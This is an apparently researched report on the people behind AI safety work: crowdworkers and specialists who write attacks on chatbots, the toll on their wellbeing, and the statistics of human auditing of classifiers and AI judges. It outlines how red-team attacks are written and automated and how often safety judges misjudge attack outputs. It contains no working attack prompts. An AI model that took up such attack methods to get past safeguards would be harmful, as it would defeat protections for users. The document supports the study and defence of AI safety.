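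Formal protections are not enough if workers lose pay by using them or do not ask for help. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off the worst content, but that they often got few or no tasks when they did, and no pay for the time. The DEF CON organisers took nobody using the on-call therapists as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who need help may not ask for it. They also fear that automation will make the remaining work less visible and draw money away from supporting the people who do it. A company could cut total exposure and still leave its few remaining red teamers with less help than before.

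## People who write attacks on AI models

The 50 or so crowdworkers who wrote most of the attacks in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues spent little time on it, at most 62 hours each on average. They wrote roughly 620 attacks each, and workers could finish at least ten an hour. All 324 workers together spent no more than about 3,900 hours, a little over two years of full-time work for one person. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task of five attacks, or about $930 to $1,180 for 620 attacks.

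Paying by the task rewarded speed, and some workers kept sending the same request with a word or two changed. A worker who sent many requests could therefore have done a lot of reading but come up with very few new attacks.

### The 2022 red team and its reviewers

The crowdworkers chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within what they could tolerate. In the 1,000 attacks that reviewers later tagged, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and unethical behaviour such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism came up less often. Letting people avoid upsetting topics protects them, but it means few people test the worst ones, so a developer who wants those covered has to ask someone to do it.

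How much harmful text a red teamer reads also depends on the model they attack. More than half of the attacks (21,957) went to chatbots whose only protection was a prompt with examples of good behaviour. Chatbots trained with RLHF got harder to attack as they got larger. A red teamer attacking a well-defended model reads fewer harmful answers in an hour but has to think up more attacks that fail. Safer models, including those trained with AI feedback, should therefore reduce the amount of harmful text red teamers read, but not the amount they write.

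Ganguli and colleagues thought reading finished attacks might be riskier than writing them, so they gave the review task only to workers from Upwork, a freelancing platform, with whom they had a closer relationship. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many transcripts they finished, and they could talk to the researchers and to each other in a shared chat channel. The well-being survey drew on a pool of 15 people. If those 15 did all 3,000 readings, three for each transcript, they read an average of about 200 transcripts each.

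Anthropic deliberately concentrated this exposure on fewer people so that it could support them. This can expose each person to more harmful material and still be better than spreading it among hundreds of strangers who have nobody to talk to.

The survey asked reviewers how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). They reported little distress, averaging 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. They also reported some mild positive feelings, averaging 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, and just under 1 for inspired and determined. Several wrote that they enjoyed the work.

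These results rest on 49 responses from reviewers to an optional survey that the researchers sent out by hand, and an average can hide one person who was badly upset. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that the attack writers also enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions, but they published only the reviewers' ratings. Answers from the 50 people who wrote most of the attacks would matter most here.

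### Letting a model write the attacks

Ganguli and colleagues already wanted to compare human red teaming with automated methods, because human work is expensive and possibly slow at scale. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack.

Automated red teaming generally works as a loop:

1. A developer gives an attacking model a description of the harm to look for, often with a few examples.
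2. The attacking model writes a large number of prompts, and the chatbot under test answers them.
3. A classifier or an AI judge scores each answer for how harmful it is.
4. Software keeps the prompts that drew the highest scores and uses them as examples for the next round. Alternatively, the developer uses the scores to train the attacking model, much as RLHF uses a preference model's scores to train a chatbot.

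An attacking model trained only to maximize its score tends to find one weakness and keep exploiting it, so developers may also reward it for variety.

People still decide what to look for and usually supply the first examples. An early automated system that Ganguli and colleagues cite started from about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots. It then found offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private data. Anthropic published its 38,961 attacks partly to help others build such systems. Examples that one person writes in an afternoon can therefore be used in automated testing for years.

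Developers still use human red teamers mainly to find what the automated loop misses. According to Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group that works against online child abuse, expert red teamers can find new kinds of attack and subtle failures, but they can't produce enough attempts to show how often a model fails. Automated tests cover far more cases and give better statistics, but may be worse at finding new strategies. The guide gives no data for this comparison, and the gap could narrow as attacking models improve.

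The 2022 study offers some evidence that a few specialists find problems a crowd misses. Anthropic staff discovered a type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful computer code, although the chatbots had learned some programming. Crowdworkers also asked about bombs and drugs, but they may not have known enough chemistry to tell whether the answers were dangerous. The researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise.

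If developers have models write most attacks and specialists write the rest, people could write far fewer attacks but spend more total hours on them. A specialist writing attacks full time would pass 62 hours, the most that an average heavy contributor spent in 2022, in about eight working days. Three such specialists would work more hours in a year than all 324 crowdworkers did in the whole study. Both could happen even if models wrote 99% of the attacks.

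Such a rise in hours could easily go unreported. The Tech Coalition wants companies to publish more about their tests, because a count of 500 harmful outputs is hard to interpret without knowing whether it came from 1,000 attempts or 10 million. It asks them to explain what they tested, how and why, and what they changed as a result, but not how many people did the testing or how long they spent on it. A company could therefore follow this advice fully without disclosing how much harmful content each tester was exposed to.

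### Whether playing the attacker does its own harm

Pendse and colleagues worry more about the writers, whereas Ganguli and colleagues worried more about the readers. Pendse and colleagues start their argument with people who did real harm. Several studies found that US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for the veterans' exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have elevated rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Pendse and colleagues attribute these problems to moral injury and to the gap people may see between who they are and who they think they should be.

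The veterans are relevant because the adjustment for exposure separates the effect of doing harm from the effect of seeing it. But the veterans killed people, and a red teamer knows that nobody gets hurt.

Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study. Participants had to give a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a word-memory task. They knew she was not real, yet their bodies and behaviour showed stress. Some participants dealt with her only through text, as a red teamer deals with a chatbot. Their stress also rose, but by less than that of participants who could see and hear her.

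So people can still feel stress when they hurt a victim they know is fictional. The study is weaker evidence about red teaming as a job, because stress during one session may not last, and the text version, which is closest to the work, had the smaller effect. Participants also hurt someone who seemed to suffer, whereas a red teamer who gets a model to write racist abuse has no victim on the screen and has the comfort of knowing that the work is meant to prevent such abuse.

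The comparison with actors concerns a different part of the work: imagining another person from the inside. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook the characters' thoughts for their own. These cases show that a role can affect someone after the performance ends, but not how often this happens. Because the actors who played patients were portraying people who suffer, their experience may be more relevant to red teamers who pose as vulnerable users than to those who pose as attackers.

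In the same passage, Pendse and colleagues mention content moderators who came to hold the fringe views they had been reading. This counts against the paper's distinction, because if people can absorb a view just by reading it often, playing the part may add little to the effect.

Two people who had done red teaming wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that it "takes a deep emotional toll", and red teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts in interviews with Zhang and colleagues. Pendse and colleagues report that the better these interviewees were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. This is the best evidence that writing attacks is itself harmful, since a moderator has no comparable reason to feel ashamed of being good at the job. But better red teamers also get more harmful answers to read, which could explain part of the pattern.

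A fairly simple experiment could separate the harm of playing an attacker from the harm of reading the content. Researchers could give each red teamer's finished conversations to a second person who only reads them, and compare how the two people feel over the following weeks. They could also test a remedy that Pendse and colleagues borrow from the theatre, where actors use set routines to leave a role behind. Red teamers might use a separate account for attacks and talk with colleagues afterwards about how the role felt. If the routines help writers much more than readers, the role probably causes some of the harm.

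### Attacking a model with stereotypes about oneself

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how people felt immediately before and after writing attacks. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, whose graduates can face discrimination in hiring and dating. Participants tried to get commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to express that prejudice.

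The researchers warned applicants about the content and turned away seven who showed signs of trauma-related stress. Participants had 20 minutes of training, then wrote attacks for 45 minutes while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Participants then had a break with a guided breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing. Each person received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

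The 20 participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. The table shows how their scores changed. Effect sizes are given as Cohen's d, calculated here as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Change after 45 minutes of attacks |
|---|---|
| Distress, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Rose (1.08) |
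| Negative feelings | Rose (1.00) |
| Expecting others to stereotype one's group | Rose (0.71) |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell (0.47) |
| Self-esteem | No significant change |
| Positive feelings | No significant change |

The fall in esteem for the group barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and with six measures it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rises in distress and negative feelings is much stronger. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, others felt ashamed or drained, and two feared their future might not turn out well. None later reported lasting distress to the researchers.

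Participants also found the work rewarding. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Some felt proud when an attack worked, even though the answer hurt them, and many believed they were protecting others like themselves. They had rarely found a safe place to talk about this kind of discrimination. Red teamers can evidently enjoy work that distresses them, so a company can't conclude from their enjoyment that the work does them no harm.

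In the interviews, both writing attacks and reading the answers affected participants. One participant's attacks all failed to produce the prejudiced answers he was after, but he still felt ashamed because he had drawn on his own experiences to try to make the chatbot call him inferior. Another felt guilty about making up stories of discrimination, and hesitated because the prompts went against her values. One woman said of reading an AI's answer that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

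Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so the scores can't show how much of the distress came from writing, from reading or from thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. A group that read the same answers without attacking the model would have helped separate these effects. The participants were also trying to elicit prejudice against themselves, and someone who spends the same time on a stereotype about strangers might feel much less distress. The reviewers at Anthropic, who could skip any transcript, reported far milder feelings, but they used a different scale and gave no ratings beforehand.

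The study points to a way automation could concentrate exposure on particular groups. Stereotypes can be subtle and depend on local culture, which is one of the main reasons to keep human testers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If models take over the attacks that anyone could write, a larger share of the attacks left for people will require this kind of personal knowledge. The most useful red teamers would then be members of the stereotyped groups.

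### Child sexual abuse material

Testing for child sexual abuse material has worked differently because making the material can be a crime even when the purpose is safety. According to the Tech Coalition, companies may instead test related but lawful content or behaviour that shows whether a safeguard works. This limits what companies can learn, but it also keeps red teamers from seeing some of the worst material except by accident. The coalition advises companies to decide in advance how staff should report any illegal content they come across.

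The law in the United Kingdom was especially strict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that creating or possessing such material was illegal in all contexts, so developers and child protection groups could not test directly whether a model would produce it. A Home Office minister wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not check whether their safeguards worked.

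The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, offers a way around this. Section 111, in force since 29 June, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The defence can cover child abuse images, AI systems built to generate them, guides to abusing children, extreme pornography, and sexual images of adults made or shared without consent. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

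Section 111 gives a tester no new protection until ministers have made the regulations and approved that tester.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations to test models, under strict conditions. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. The foundation, which already assesses abuse images found online, says it is ready to help. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, it objects that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them" and calls for mandatory checks before release.

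For AI-generated abuse images, the law concentrates exposure on fewer people, whatever effect AI feedback has. Lawful testers have so far had little reason to see newly generated images, because they were not allowed to try to make them. Authorised testing will add some exposure, all of it within a few organisations. A model could write the prompts, but a person may still have to confirm what the tested system produced.

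The tests could also spare other people from viewing harmful images. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). If developers find and fix the weaknesses that let models produce such images, the foundation's analysts and platforms' moderators should have fewer to review. It is hard to predict how many fewer, because offenders also further train ordinary models on abuse images, which may remove the developer's safeguards.

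The government has at least recognised the risk to testers. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to convene a group of experts who would, among other tasks, support researchers who might be "emotionally affected by the testing process". Section 111 does not mention testers' welfare, but it includes a broad power to set conditions, which ministers could use to limit testers' hours or require counselling before they authorise anyone.

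## People who check classifiers and AI judges

People who check a machine's labels look for its mistakes, unlike red teamers, who look for harmful answers. A classifier scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold, but the scores can't show how often the classifier is wrong. To measure its error rate, a developer has to compare its labels with more trustworthy ones, which for harmful content still come from human auditors. How much the auditors have to read depends on how rare the harm is and how precisely the developer wants to know the error rate.

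### A million conversations

Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 4,975 | 990,025 | 995,000 |
| Total | 9,725 | 990,275 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 49%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 95%, which leaves a miss rate of 5%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when harm is this rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.5% of conversations correctly, slightly more than this one's 99.48%.

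Auditors can quickly measure precision by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. About 380 are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and nearly 190 of those will be harmful.

Estimating the miss rate takes far more reading, because only about one in 3,960 unflagged conversations is harmful. If auditors find n misses, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√n of the estimate. For a margin of 20% either way, which would put the miss rate between 4% and 6%, they need to find (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, misses. Finding that many by random sampling means reading about 380,000 conversations. At a minute each, this would take one person more than three years of full-time work, and they would come across a harmful conversation about once every eight working days. This is the kind of dull monitoring that Bainbridge described, and a bored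 auditor will overlook some misses.

Auditors can skip most of that reading if they know where the classifier tends to go wrong. Suppose 80% of the misses are in the 1% of unflagged conversations that scored closest to the threshold. Those roughly 9,900 conversations would contain 200 misses, so an auditor would find 96 misses by reading about 4,750 conversations. The reading falls 80-fold, to about two weeks of work, but the auditor still reads 96 harmful conversations, at about ten a day, which is 80 times the previous daily rate.

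Those 4,750 readings measure only the misses near the threshold. The other 50 misses are spread over about 980,000 conversations that the classifier passed with high confidence. To estimate all the misses to within 20%, auditors could read the whole 1% near the threshold and roughly 109,000 of the remaining conversations. They would read less than a third as many conversations as random sampling requires, but about 206 of them would be harmful instead of 96. Reading less near the threshold and more elsewhere would reduce the exposure but take longer.

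A developer that needs only an upper limit on the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful can get one with much less exposure. If auditors read 30,000 random unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below one in 10,000. The classifier in the example would almost certainly fail this test. Auditors checking a classifier good enough to pass would see almost nothing disturbing, so better classifiers reduce exposure for this kind of check.

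### Active learning at OpenAI

In active learning, which researchers have used since at least the 1990s, a model helps choose which examples people label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why OpenAI needed it for its moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. To find 96 examples by random sampling, people would have had to read about 240,000 prompts for self-harm and 565,000 for hateful threats.

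OpenAI drew three samples of prompts from its traffic. One was random, one contained prompts that the current classifier scored as likely to be harmful, and one contained prompts with the most uncertain scores. People labelled the selected prompts, then OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

Markov and colleagues compared active sampling with random sampling over three rounds, using about 2,000 labels per method in each round. About 40% of the actively chosen samples contained undesired content, against 3.4% of the random ones, so labellers read about 2,400 undesired samples with active sampling and 200 with random sampling. Not all of this content was disturbing, since about a quarter of the actively chosen samples had sexual content, a category that includes ordinary erotica.

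The extra exposure produced a better classifier, as active learning improved performance more than random sampling did in every category. Labellers would have had to read about 71,000 randomly chosen samples to see as much undesired content. Active learning therefore saves developers a great deal of labelling, but it makes the remaining labelling much more unpleasant per hour.

OpenAI also audited its labellers. Markov and colleagues found that random checks were a poor use of auditors' time, because labellers can score very well by getting the many harmless samples right. Instead, for each category they checked 10 samples that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier rated as probably undesired. Across eight categories, that is only 160 readings per audit. But with 10 samples, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so these audits could catch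 a labeller who had badly misunderstood a rule but could not measure small differences.

### How many labels an AI judge needs

Researchers often use AI judges in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They usually check a judge by having people label some of the same answers and reporting how often the judge and the people agree. If agreement is near 90%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 human-labelled answers (0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.03)²).

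Several recent safety benchmarks use far fewer human-labelled items. People labelled 100 items or fewer for each of *Chain of Risk* (2026), which covers harmful reasoning in models that think before they answer, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable chatbot behaviour, and *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers simulated counselling sessions. They labelled 3,000 for *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages.

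| Benchmark | Items with human labels | People per item | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---:|---|---|
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 | 3 | 85% for reasoning, 87% for answers |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 2 | 87% (kappa 0.71) |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 | 2 | 78% to 87% (kappa 0.33 to 0.39) |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | At least 1 | Kappa 0.64 |

With 80 items, an agreement rate of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The check takes only 240 readings, with three people reading 80 items each. AI judges now require so little human reading partly because researchers accept rough estimates of how good the judges are.

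The biggest checks don't always involve disturbing content. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people each labelled 997 answers, but the subject was research misconduct.

Percent agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. If a judge and a person each pick 90% of answers at random to call harmful, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33. A similar effect probably occurred in *MHSafeEval*, where the sample covered seven kinds of harm and most of the dialogues seem to have been harmful.

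A judge can be biased even when its agreement rate is measured precisely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 10 points if all its mistakes go in the same direction. In the worst case, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than 20 points, but leading models often differ by only a few.

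### Why several people read each item

People also disagree with each other about what is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues found low agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32) among the ratings that each attack's writer and three reviewers gave on a five-point scale. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no, and to 0.55 when the writer's ratings were also left out.

If people are this inconsistent, even a perfect judge would often disagree with any one of them, so developers often take the majority view of several people. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Using three people instead of one also triples the number of times someone has to read harmful content.

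In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated because the same ambiguous cases confuse them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared non-expert reviewers' labels for adult content on the image-sharing platform with expert labels. The majority vote of three reviewers was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 suggests that clearer questions can be a cheaper way to improve labels than adding reviewers. Tian and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or failed training. Both can be fixed without having more people read each post.

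### When judges meet attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest recent human check of safety judges. The researchers used five attack methods on four openly available models, with 100 harmful requests, and had an AI judge score the answers. People then labelled 6,642 answers that the judge had scored as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were.

The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired workers through the data-labelling company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. They didn't have people read the answers that the first judge passed as safe, because one of the attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. Reading enough of these answers to find the harmful ones would have used up the budget. The study shows how often the first judge raised false alarms, but not how often it missed harmful answers.

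Four other judges then labelled a set of the same answers, half harmful and half harmless, and on average were right little more than half the time. This understates how well judges do in everyday use, because one judge had already marked every answer in the set as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The four judges were also specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But whether an attack counts as a success depends on the answers that remain after this kind of filtering. Correcting for false alarms substantially lowered the success rates of several attacks, and the attack that had looked best on one model came out worst.

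This gives developers a reason to have people check the answers a judge marks as harmful. At the study's rate, a person would read between four and five flagged answers for each one that was actually harmful. If a more accurate judge were right about 90% of its flags, nine in ten of the answers people checked would be harmful.

### Every category, language and release

A classifier with 95% recall overall may not do equally well on self-harm and hate speech, or in English and Bengali. A developer needs human labels for each combination of harm type and language it wants to measure separately.

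Suppose it audits eight categories in ten languages for four releases a year, and each of the 320 audits looks like the example above. Counting misses near the threshold takes about 1.5 million readings and exposes auditors to about 31,000 harmful conversations. Measuring precision takes only 123,000 readings but exposes them to about 60,000 harmful conversations. At a minute per conversation, the two tasks together need about 15 full-time people. If they share the work evenly, each reads about 27 harmful conversations a day. The precision checks take slightly more than one full-time job, and if one person does nearly all of them, that person reads more than 230 harmful conversations a day.

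Developers can avoid exposing checkers to harmful text by not testing a classifier. Markov and colleagues wrote in 2022 that only about 5% of their training samples were not in English and that they had not rigorously tested the classifier in other languages. Users in those languages therefore got a filter of unknown quality.

Language also limits who can share the reading. If a language had few available auditors, each would have to read more answers. The 3,000 answers for *IndicSafe* went to 18 bilingual people, an average of at least 167 each. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers labelled each answer in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and the judge's yes-or-no decisions agreed well with theirs, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84.

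New model releases are a problem because a judge that works on one model's answers may fail on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's. The researchers used only five attacks because each added attack or model multiplied the labelling.

Some human labels can be reused, though. Tian and colleagues had experts label a "golden set" of adult content, with roughly equal numbers of posts that did and didn't break the rules. Pinterest can test any new model or prompt on this set without anyone reading the posts again. This can save a lot of reading, because the company can test hundreds of prompts this way. But experts relabel the set when Pinterest changes a policy, and they keep adding new kinds of posts so that it stays up to date.

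Reusing labels works less well for judging chatbots, because a new chatbot writes new answers to the old prompts and the old labels don't apply to them. Pinterest can reuse its labels because a photo stays the same when the company changes its classifier.

### Combining a few human labels with many from a model

Statisticians have developed ways to correct a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones. In prediction-powered inference, a judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's total:

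estimated harm rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge marks 8% of 100,000 answers as harmful. On a sample of 400, it marks 8.5% as harmful, while people mark 6%. Subtracting the 2.5-point difference from 8% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this correction works even if the judge is biased, and that researchers can give the judge less weight when it is unreliable. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

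The method can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Dorner and colleagues proved that this factor is never more than two when the judge is no more accurate at judging than the tested model is at its own task. In a safety test, the model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are safe, so it is hardest for a judge to be more accurate than the very safe models that developers most want to check.

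The classifier from the first example is right 99.48% of the time, but 99.5% of the conversations are harmless, so the limit applies. People working alone would have to read about 19,100 random conversations to estimate the harm rate to within 20%, and would see 96 harmful ones. With the classifier's help, they would read about 10,300 and see just over 50. This saves less reading time than auditors save by concentrating on the threshold, but it cuts exposure almost in half without raising density.

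A much more accurate judge could get past the limit. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model, each human label could be worth up to eight. Detecting harm may also be easier than answering difficult questions safely, so a specialised judge could do much better. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, gains above a factor of two appeared almost only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but a better judge helps only if it improves more than the models it tests.

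*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a few human labels to adjust an AI judge's ratings. The adjusted ratings were more accurate than the raw ones on every dataset tested. Ratings from a simple logistic regression were too, so developers may get some of the benefit without a complicated method.

Dorner's limit assumes that people label a random sample, so choosing items more selectively can beat it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which the AI's labels guide which items people check next. Repeatedly looking at the results and stopping when they seem good enough ordinarily makes the margin of error unreliable, but this method keeps it valid whenever the audit stops. Auditors can therefore stop as soon as they know enough, instead of guessing a sample size in advance and reading the whole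 sample. The items they read may still be more harmful than average.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest uses several of these ideas. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views go to posts that break its rules. The system is more likely to sample posts that many people saw and that a safety model rates as risky. A language model labels the sample, and the system then gives the risky posts less weight so they don't inflate the estimate. This sampling raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

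False positives matter most here. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are wrong. Pinterest can correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the measured rate and dividing by the recall minus the false positive rate. In the million conversations, the classifier flags 0.9725%, and (0.9725% − 0.5%) ÷ (95% − 0.5%) gives the true rate, 0.5%. But when harm is rare, small errors in the human check change the result a lot. If auditors had put the false positive rate at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the result would have been 0.39%.

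Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model with the majority view of three people. It then sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and retests the model on expert labels whenever the model changes. Dobi and colleagues write that this arrangement minimises human exposure to harmful content. Exposure per label must have fallen, since the system labels more than a million items a day and people check only some of them. But Dobi and colleagues don't report how many items people check. Those items come from the same risk-weighted sample, so violations should be 6 to 11 times more common among them than in a sample weighted only by views.

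People used to label samples monthly or quarterly, and now they check some every day. As with Constitutional AI, many of the model's labels didn't replace human reading, because people would never have made so many. But Tian and colleagues report that switching from three human labels per item to a language model cut the cost of this work more than 30-fold. This suggests that people read much less, although reviewers' hours would be better evidence.

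### Second judges, paraphrases and blurring

If one AI judge makes mistakes, a developer might add more AI judges instead of human reviewers. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models caught more violations with fewer false alarms than a typical single model. The vote came close to the quality of a single human reviewer. When models label content more accurately, auditors have fewer errors to correct.

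Adding more judges is much less useful for finding out how many errors remain. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and averaging their scores did not fix the mismatch with people's ratings. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a way to measure how consistent judges are across six safety criteria without human labels. Auditors can use disagreement to find answers that at least one judge got wrong, but people would still have to read some of the answers on which all the judges agree, because the judges may all be wrong.

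Another approach is to soften what auditors see, for example by blurring images. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring lowered viewers' average distress rating from 3.38 to 2.30 but made it much harder to tell what the pictures showed. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) raises the same problem. In other studies, moderators could reveal parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which helps with easy cases but exposes them to the details of difficult ones.

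Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that hides the group a hateful comment targets and has a language model rewrite the offensive parts. Eighty people reviewed 100 comments for a fictional news site, some with the tool and some without. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and people who saw rewritten comments caught slightly more of the hate speech. Many said in interviews that the tool gave them time to prepare for the original wording, but people who used it were no less tired or upset afterwards than those who didn't.

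The participants who saw softened comments also rated them as less severe. This matters little if auditors only answer yes or no, but it would distort any check of how well a judge grades severity. Summaries would probably have the same drawback. With either softened comments or summaries, what the auditor sees depends on a model's output. If that model misses a coded threat, it may leave the threat out of its paraphrase, and the auditor will agree with the classifier that the message is harmless. Some auditors would have to read the original text to catch such mistakes.

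## People who review escalated cases

A reviewer of escalated cases decides what happens to a particular post or user, so somebody has to look at every case the company has promised to review, whereas an auditor can stop once a sample is large enough. In the earlier example of a million conversations, auditors measuring precision read nearly 190 harmful ones, while staff who had to decide what to do about every flagged conversation would read 4,750.

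### Which cases reach people

TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* lists four ways a video can reach a human moderator. The company's software may flag a possible violation, but without enough confidence to remove the video. A user may report the video. It may get so many views that the company wants a second check. Or its creator may appeal against its removal. The software publishes videos in which it detects no violation and removes those it flags with enough confidence, usually for clear-cut violations such as nudity.

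A video can take any of these routes without being disturbing. Most popular videos are presumably harmless, and many appeals come from people whose videos the software should have left alone. Cases that people disagree about may also be milder than average. For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London with support from a trade union. When moderators there disagree about a video, a quality analyst settles it. One analyst, a former moderator, said analysts were "not as exposed as the moderators", though she still saw graphic material, including a video of a man whose kidnappers had mutilated him.

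Threats to life go to human reviewers because a person has to decide whether to call for help, even when software has identified a suicide threat with high confidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also keeps people in charge of reports to law enforcement. Better classifiers won't shrink this part of the queue, and may lengthen it by finding more people in danger.

Chatbot developers also use human reviewers for such cases. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI may inform the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI did not then refer self-harm cases to the police. The next month it introduced parental controls, under which a small team also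 reviews signs that a teenager may be in acute distress, and OpenAI can then alert the parents. Anthropic lets designated safety staff read conversations with Claude when this is needed to enforce its usage policy.

A small team may be exposed to a lot of harmful content or only a little, depending on how many conversations the software escalates and what it does with the rest.

### What the machine decides alone

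Suppose ten reviewers together see 1,000 items a day, 100 of them disturbing. Each reviewer sees 100 items, including ten disturbing ones. The company then brings in an AI system and keeps only as many reviewers as it needs if each still sees 100 items a day.

| What the AI does alone | Items left | Disturbing items left | Reviewers needed | Disturbing items per reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
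| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Removes 80 clear violations | 920 | 20 | About 9 | About 2 |
| Clears 800 harmless items | 200 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Does both | 120 | 20 | About 1 | About 17 |

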